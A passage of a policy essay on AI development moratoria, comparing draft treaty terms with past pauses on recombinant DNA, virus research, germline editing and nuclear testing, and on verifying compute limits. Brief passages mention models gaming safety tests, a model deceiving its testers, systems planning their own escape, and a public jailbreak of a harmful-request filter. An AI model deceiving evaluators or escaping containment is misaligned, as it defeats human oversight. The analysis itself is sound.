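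A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke imagines an outside country acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve months to build, but one frontier facility took about four. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train. Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

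Even if its assumptions are correct, the calculation works only if a member detects the construction on the first day and gives notice immediately. If detection took two months, the outsider would have a two-month head start.

It also assumes that the limit is close to the frontier, so that reaching it takes a large new data centre. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The chips would have cost about $31 million in 2025 and could fit into an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction could take less time if smaller facilities were enough. With a low limit, no practical notice period could keep members ahead of the first outside run, so they would need early warning instead.

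Scher and colleagues treat withdrawal very differently. Their draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

Each clause fits its drafters' view of the danger. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, no member should be able to leave in order to build it, but members need a quick way out if the greater danger is a rival building it first. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to surrender its chips when leaving a treaty it no longer wanted, so the stricter clause would mainly constrain smaller countries.

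### Consensus and consent as conditions

The best-known conditions for lifting a moratorium come from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which also published the 2023 letter. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement has no time limit and does not ask anyone to stop training ordinary models.

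The wording started an argument, which Mowshowitz covered in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* on the blog thezvi. The policy writer Dean Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban. The demand for safety first worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

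Ball is right that scientists would want evidence from strong systems before agreeing that stronger ones were safe, and that a broad prohibition could prevent them from getting it. The Statement could still be useful, since a public demand can come before a detailed law. But any law based on it would need exceptions for experiments, or the first condition might never be met.

Scher and colleagues suggest more conditions: an alignment field (one that studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Governments might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. These are suggestions in the accompanying paper, but the draft's article on duration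 gives the agreement unlimited duration and sets no test for ending it. In practice, the agreement would end or loosen when the United States and China agreed that it should, after a review conference or at any other time. Under Finke's classification, the draft comes close to having no relaxation condition.

### Three hard cases

If 70% of experts thought superintelligence could now be built safely and 30% didn't, few people would call that a consensus, though neither the Statement nor the MIRI paper defines the term. A vote count also doesn't measure the size of the risk. If the majority put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the minority put it at 20%, the average estimate would be 6.7%. A council should therefore ask for estimates and reasons as well as votes. It would also have to decide who counts as an expert, since AI companies employ many of the people who know most. Finke recommends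 surveying American and Chinese experts now, but expects contradictory answers.

The prohibition in the Statement would continue in this case. Under the MIRI draft, the two governments could still lift the restrictions if both sided with the 70%, but either one could keep them by siding with the 30%. Under Finke's plan, the same disagreement among the members would end the moratorium after five years.

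A model could pass an agreed safety test because its developers have learned what the test rewards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Small changes to a question can alter the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. In an example from Finke, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a system designed to block harmful requests, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

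The Statement doesn't rely on any single test, so scientists could discount a result they distrusted, but only if they had independent access to the model. The years-long record in the MIRI paper is a better defence, because developers can't easily train for problems that nobody has thought of yet. But most of that record would come from models below the training limit, and methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. The draft lets the technical body run and change its own tests, but also lets governments learn which tests it uses. Keeping some of them secret from everyone outside the body would make it harder for developers to train for them.

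The Statement's conditions don't address the last case, a country outside the agreement that approaches the training limit. Members who followed the conditions literally would keep waiting for consensus while the outsider passed the limit. Scher and colleagues would tighten enforcement instead, beginning with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the outsider's AI hardware, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The plan is much less believable if the outsider has nuclear weapons. The MIRI paper also concedes that leaders might weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

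A low limit makes this case less urgent. An outside country that reached 10²⁴ FLOP would still be far below the frontier, and members could keep using their existing models. Unless the outsider had found much better methods, members would have time to negotiate before it overtook them. They would not have that time under Finke's limit, which is near the frontier.

### Too long or too short

Critics fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts past moratoria that ended quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 pause on gene splicing, with those that later became indefinite legal bans. It argues that an indefinite AI pause would be much worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall, and that campaigning for a "pause" without specifying its length makes an indefinite one more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the trade-off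 between the risk of catastrophe and the benefits people lose by waiting. Under many assumptions, the best course in his models is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Demanding conditions could make a moratorium permanent without anybody intending it. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's criteria. The comparison is a little unfair, because few inventors have said their product might kill everyone. Still, officials have a personal reason to keep asking for more evidence, because they get blamed for approving something disastrous but rarely for delaying a cure.

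How long a moratorium lasts depends heavily on whether a condition, once met, stays met. Suppose the parties review four conditions every three years, and each has an independent 50% chance of being met at any review. If a condition then stays met, all four will be met after about ten and a half years on average. If conditions can lapse and all four must hold at the same review, the average wait is 48 years. Public support can lapse, for instance after a scandal. In a poll released with the Statement, 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo. There is little polling in most other countries, so nobody knows how far the world is from "strong public buy-in".

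People who think alignment is very difficult fear instead that the moratorium will end before anyone has solved the problem. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be long enough. A common reply is that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough may already be too dangerous to trust.

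Companies that expect a moratorium to lapse on a known date can spend the last year preparing their largest training runs, and everyone who wants it to lapse knows when to lobby. Finke's plan would have both problems after five years and again after seven. But an agreement with no end date might never attract enough members to begin, in which case a five-year pause would be better.

Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would ease both fears. The parties could approve a modest increase on much weaker evidence than they would need to permit superintelligence, so the limit would be less likely to stay frozen forever for lack of complete consensus. Each step would also produce evidence about the next. The increases would have to be small, because nobody knows which one would make models dangerous, and the new models would have to stay in monitored facilities while inspectors tested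 them. If a model turned out to be deceiving its testers, the parties could lower the limit again, but lowering it would do little good if copies of the model were already circulating.

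## Moratoria on biological research: gene splicing, dangerous viruses and heritable editing

Biologists began a moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. In 1975 they agreed to resume most of them under strict conditions, which they loosened over the following years as the work proved safe. Later moratoria in biology went less smoothly, and a scientist in China made genetically edited babies despite calls not to.

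### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another to make "recombinant DNA". Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning work that might have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Within two years a new enzyme had made splicing much easier. Worried scientists wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

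The committee's answer appeared in the journal *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or in other viruses

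The Berg letter asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into bacteria. It asked them to defer certain other experiments until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the spliced DNA spreading. The letter had no legal force and no procedure for exceptions. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to test the hazards, develop safer procedures and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew what the pause was for and roughly when they would discuss ending it.

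About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had a plan for containing the hazards, though still very little data on them. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions had four levels, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Some experiments would stay on hold, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

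The best idea at the meeting was to breed weakened bacteria that died outside the laboratory, which biologists expected to make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". NIH included this in its guidelines of June 1976. One category required strains of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The strictest category also required researchers to test the strains by feeding them to animals.

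By January 1979 no experiment had caused harm, and NIH eased the rules for *E. coli*. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments needed no approval and some high schools taught them. The guidelines have lasted half a century, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026).

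The Berg letter allowed research to resume once scientists had either measured the hazards or found ways to contain them. If it had required them to measure the hazards first, the pause might have lasted for years, because measuring them required experiments. An AI moratorium could likewise end either because stronger systems are safe or because developers can reliably contain them, although containing a system that can plan its own escape is a much harder problem.

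### Why scientists complied, and whom they left out

Scientists observed the pause universally, by Berg and Singer's account. They had protested loudly about it, so agreement alone doesn't explain their compliance.

Scientists observed the recombinant DNA pause partly because NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its support. The field was also small, and the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose laboratories had pioneered the technique. The pause lasted only seven months. Scientists also get credit for their work by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to benefit.

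The pause also met little commercial opposition. The Asilomar statement noted that the technique had no practical application yet. But Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A moratorium proposed five years later would have met much more resistance.

Critics complained that scientists had settled a public matter among themselves. Berg's final invitation list for Asilomar consisted almost entirely of leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. The organisers left the ethics of altering plants, animals and people off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because such applications seemed remote.

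The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating the research it paid for. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings on experiments at the local universities. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

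The critics were partly right even about safety, where the scientists had the strongest claim to decide. Many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes, Fredrickson writes, and the Asilomar statement said they would need help from specialists in infection. In 1978 the government added members of the public to the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines. Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, had doubts about the change but later decided that it had calmed the dispute. Including such people from the start would have had few drawbacks.

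*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites the early guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists can do so, but the body that wrote these guidelines also controlled the grants.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered work that would make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses spread more easily among mammals, and experiments with the strains that already spread among ferrets. The announcement included no procedure for exceptions.

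CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that Michael Osterholm, a member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to devise an international plan. Osterholm was right, and the researchers extended the pause to about a year. They ended it in January 2013. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had been "met in some countries" and were close to being met in others.

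The researchers whose experiments were on hold also decided when the condition for resuming them had been met. Governments had not yet agreed on a common standard. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, noted that Dutch advisers considered an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level adequate for the work, whereas Canada's health agency required the highest. The pause gave regulators time to think, but each country remained free to choose a level of risk that others would share, because an escaped virus would not have stayed within its borders.

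### The funding pause of 2014–2017

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped releasing new money for "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading among mammals through the air. According to a U.S. Government question-and-answer document, researchers on government contracts had to stop, but the government asked those with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Privately funded work could continue.

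According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of a federal funding agency could grant an exception if they found the research "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that ten of them, on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* repeats these figures from *The New York Times*.

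An exemption rate of nearly half could mean that officials were too lenient or that the pause covered too much research. There is evidence for the second. WGBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014) reported that the influenza researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry told the biosecurity board her stop order covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. But the pause explicitly excluded most testing of natural viruses. Exceptions can correct mistakes like that, but only for researchers who apply and are able to wait for a decision.

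Leaving each decision to one official, the agency head, is close to a single-actor rule. It is safer than letting researchers exempt themselves, but the approval isn't independent because the agency head also runs the organisation that chose to fund the project.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, which it did in December 2017. By Finke's criteria, this condition was highly verifiable but rather inaccurate. Everyone could see whether a policy existed, but its existence didn't show that the experiments had become any safer.

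### US policy since 2025

President Trump ordered a wider halt in May 2025. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). In September, Reason (2025) reported that they had missed the deadline. The policy appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

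Research remained suspended in the meantime. NIH and other funders had paused 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that NIH had flagged 172 further awards of all kinds for possible suspension in a letter. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a rule about pandemics. The American Society for Microbiology complained in *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that some of the stop orders covered methods that tuberculosis laboratories had used safely for more than 40 years.

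The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or transmissible, weakening the effect of a vaccine, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban covers every kind of microbe, has no end date and allows no exceptions, but officials must review the policy at least every four years.

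Borderline projects go to a new independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. Agency heads can ask for a decision within 30 days in an emergency or for national security reasons. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose their funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions, and it leaves privately funded research for later legislation.

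An independent body improves on the 2014 rule, although the funding agency still makes the final decision. The definition is the weak point, because a researcher must predict before applying whether a project could have "significant negative societal consequences", and the penalties for guessing wrong are severe. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Scher and colleagues would face the same difficulty in defining research that makes AI "significantly" more capable.

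Publishing the policy didn't restart the paused projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept them on hold until the agency had issued detailed rules. An AI moratorium that lasts until officials write a policy could also overrun, so it should specify what happens if they are late.

### Editing the human germ line

Changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos pass to later generations. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought nobody should consider making such changes in people without clear medical benefit and "absolute assurance of complete safety". The question became urgent after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes.

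In 2015 some researchers called for a moratorium on heritable editing. An international summit that December used softer wording, declaring that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was broad societal consensus. The *Statement on Superintelligence* set almost the same two conditions for AI ten years later. The summit approved of laboratory research on embryos. Its declaration was not binding, and it gave no institution the job of deciding whether the conditions had been met.

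In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, which broke Chinese guidelines. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A third edited child had been born by then.

This is a nearly pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since thousands of scientists could have tried the experiment and one did. The incentive to publish had helped to enforce the pause of 1974, but here it encouraged the experiment, because He expected to become famous for being first. The project was also easy to hide because an edited embryo, unlike an underground nuclear test, gives off no signal that a distant instrument could detect.

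In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed a firmer arrangement in the journal *Nature*. Governments would allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, any country could permit a particular use without other countries' consent, provided it gave public notice, consulted them for about two years and established broad agreement among its own people.

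Letting countries decide for themselves is reasonable for heritable genome editing, where most of the risk falls on the edited children and their descendants, but it would be a poor rule for AI systems that could harm people everywhere. Governments never adopted the proposal as a treaty, though many countries ban heritable editing in their own laws. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, so an important part of the industry still supports restraint.

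### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without provoking a normal immune response, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the biologists working on the problem think it would take many years.

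CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts how, in December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect.

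Much of the difficulty is deciding where to stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would let chemists make these molecules in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would let researchers get very close to making one, but banning the components would mean giving up useful drugs. Compute limits involve a similar choice between stopping well below the dangerous level and risking a mistake about where that level is.

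The US policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but Huxiu reports that no government has yet outlawed their creation and that scientists disagree about a ban. Still, as with fishing in the Arctic, nobody has a product to give up. Scientists can also gather a good deal of evidence about the danger by studying mirror molecules, without building the organism.

### What carries over to AI

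*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, found only six episodes that somewhat resembled AI development. Private actors were more likely to restrain themselves when the field was small, the risks were salient, and the government seemed likely to intervene if they didn't. Support from eminent scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helped. AI now has some of these advantages, but its commercial position is very different from that of gene splicing.

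| | Gene splicing, 1974 | US virus research, 2014 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | small, in several countries | 21 affected projects | a few leading companies, many followers |
| Main source of money | NIH | federal agencies | private investors and customers |
| Commercial stakes | almost none yet | small | very large |
| Visibility | results published | grant records | large data centres visible, methods mostly secret |
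| Task during the pause | containment methods and guidelines | a new government policy | not agreed |

The number of laboratories is less of a problem than people often assume, because a limit set near today's frontier would affect only a few companies. If each of five companies had a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation would be about 5%. A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to many more developers, since a run of that size costs only about a million dollars. With 500 developers and the same 1% chance, at least one violation would be almost certain. A low limit therefore needs inspections, though a limit near the frontier might work for a while without them.

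No AI funder has the power that NIH had in 1974. Investors want a return, and a company that loses one investor can look for another. The nearest equivalent is control over the supply of advanced chips, which every frontier developer needs. Governments with that control could withhold chips from violators as NIH could withhold grants, but this would only constrain developers that hadn't already bought enough.

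The comparison with Asilomar is weakest on commercial stakes. The biologists gave up seven months of experiments but lost little, since their rivals had stopped too. If an AI company stopped alone for seven months while training efficiency tripled each year, its rivals could by the end get nearly twice as much from the same compute. The company would also lose customers. An AI moratorium would have most resembled the Berg letter if it had been proposed before chatbots had paying users.

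Inspectors could find a large data centre much more easily than an edited embryo, but AI research itself could be easier to hide. Academic biologists had to publish their results to get credit, whereas AI companies profit from methods they keep secret. If a company spent the pause on forbidden research, outsiders might not learn of it until the company released a better model.

The most useful lesson from Asilomar is that a pause should have a definite task. In 1974 scientists could name the safety work they wanted, and much of it took only months. AI researchers could also name several tasks, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers, but they disagree about which would be enough. The biologists could also make their bacteria safer with almost no loss to their research, because a crippled bacterium was just as good for studying genes. AI developers lack this advantage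 because customers pay for a model's abilities, and crippling the model would remove much of the reason to build it.

Berg and Singer concluded that those who had seen no danger in recombinant DNA were right. Opponents of an AI pause can fairly cite this as a false alarm from eminent scientists. But the precaution sacrificed little, and experiments done under the containment rules that followed helped scientists learn that it was unnecessary. An AI pause would sacrifice far more, so it needs better evidence of danger than the Berg letter had, or a larger possible harm.

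## Moratoria between rival states: nuclear tests and the checking of AI training

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 to September 1961, with no treaty and no inspectors. They did so even though, unlike the biologists who paused in 1974, they had plenty of reason to suspect each other of cheating.

### Two announcements instead of a treaty

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Demands for a test ban spread around the world. The Soviet Union wanted to ban tests first and set up controls later, but the United States wanted the controls first because it thought a closed society could cheat more easily.

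On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were a few weeks from starting one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. But he cared how the refusal looked. In 1954 he had already complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

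Scientists from both sides spent that July and August in Geneva working out how to detect secret tests. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when treaty negotiations would open, provided the Soviet Union stopped as well. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected to the conditions but accepted the date. All three nuclear powers ran extensive test series in the remaining two months. AI companies with two months' notice of a moratorium would presumably also bring forward their biggest training runs.

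Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, describes moratoria between states as politically but not legally binding. Governments can arrange one quickly because no parliament has to ratify it. A state can also revoke one at any time, and few include any means of verification.

### Earthquakes and big holes

The Geneva scientists agreed that they could detect tests in the air by their debris and tests in the sea by their sound. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because the only signal that reaches a distant country is a tremor, and earthquakes cause tremors too. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every station, while an earthquake should move it down at some. To tell the two apart, a network needs enough stations to read that first movement above the background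 noise.

The scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1957 American test with the energy of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons) of TNT. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations, while two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British compromise of roughly 170 stations, which was supposed to identify 90% of explosions above five kilotons.

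In January 1959 the Americans reopened the question. Their latest tests suggested the same network would be reliable only above 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true figure was about zero.

Part of the error came from converting the strength of a tremor into the size of an explosion. If *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, Romney apparently used

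*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ *Y*

which makes a magnitude of 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* for the Nevada test site and 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. The same tremor therefore meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the Americans could have policed Soviet tests far more strictly than they thought.

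A state could also try to hide its tests. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity might weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". Small experiments supported the theory, though with a lower factor, but the method proved hard to put into practice. In 1962 an American project planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons. The work was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity.

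The negotiators argued for years over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, which Burr and Montford trace to the idea of sampling a fifth of all unidentified events. The usual Soviet figure was three. By August 1962, better data suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Three visits would have covered 20% to 30% of them, enough to meet the original American standard, at least for explosions of that size. But the United States asked for eight to ten inspections, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the talks on a complete ban failed.

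Both sides' positions on inspection rested on more than seismology. Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that is behind in AI might also refuse inspectors to hide its weakness, even if it is keeping its promises.

### What ended the moratorium, and what the 1963 treaty left out

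In February 1960 France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb. That spring the negotiators came close to a partial agreement, but then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending hopes of settling the remaining issues at a summit in May.

On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It had obviously been preparing for some time, and an American panel led by Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the moratorium. The American laboratories were not ready. They hadn't even been allowed to buy cable, since that might have looked like a plan to resume testing. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

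The Soviet Union gained this advantage without cheating, by using the moratorium to prepare its next tests. Nobody had forbidden preparation, and no seismometer could detect it. A moratorium that stopped only large AI training runs would allow the same kind of preparation. A developer could design its next model and build the data centre during the pause, then start training the day it ended.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers more eager to reach an agreement, and in 1963 they dropped the issue they couldn't settle. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) also bans tests in outer space and under water, and it prohibits explosions anywhere else if their radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. It allows all other underground tests. The treaty created no inspectors or monitoring stations, because each government expected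 to detect banned tests from outside the testing country.

Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly benefited public health but did little to slow the arms race. A limit only on giant AI training runs would leave a similar gap, since developers could keep improving their methods on small clusters.

The failed negotiations led to better seismology. Before 1960, the field received about $0.7 million a year in U.S. national support. A government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year to improve it, and Congress provided roughly that much. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. If the money had come ten years earlier, the difficulty of detecting tests would have been a much weaker argument against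 a full ban. Research on verifying AI agreements is now at about the stage seismology had reached in 1958, so it makes sense to fund it before anyone is ready to sign an agreement.

### A test ban that needs 44 ratifications

Countries negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on September 10 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

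That got around one unanimity rule, but the text contained another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, while India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving nine of the 44 missing. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country ratified recently, but ratifications by states outside the 44 cannot replace the missing nine.

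The drafters made this rule because a test ban that didn't bind the nuclear powers would have achieved little. But even if each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. An AI moratorium could require the consent of only the few countries with most of the advanced chips and let the rest join later.

National moratoria have achieved much of what the treaty was meant to achieve. The five long-established nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time it was adopted, and since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon. Governments also built most of the treaty's monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The system's 50 primary seismic stations can locate tremors as small as about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.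 If the Kazakhstan formula holds for such small explosions, that magnitude corresponds to about 25 tons of TNT.

This restraint has looked shakier since late 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that some people took the order to mean explosions and others missiles. Later statements by senior officials did not settle which was meant. Russia also threatened to resume testing. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Trump also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief was still warning that any new test could lead to others.

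Cleobury argues that a long moratorium becomes an international norm, so the first state to break it suffers serious political damage. That seems right, but a norm provides no way to investigate an accusation. Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could do so, but they can't begin until the treaty is in force.

### What a seismometer for AI would have to detect

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. The closest equivalent for a training run is its heavy use of electricity. An H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, as much as over 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could find a site that large from satellite pictures and grid connections. A thousand chips, which could reach the limit in the MIRI draft within a month, draw 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable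 for a factory, and sixteen draw about as much as two electric cars charging at home.

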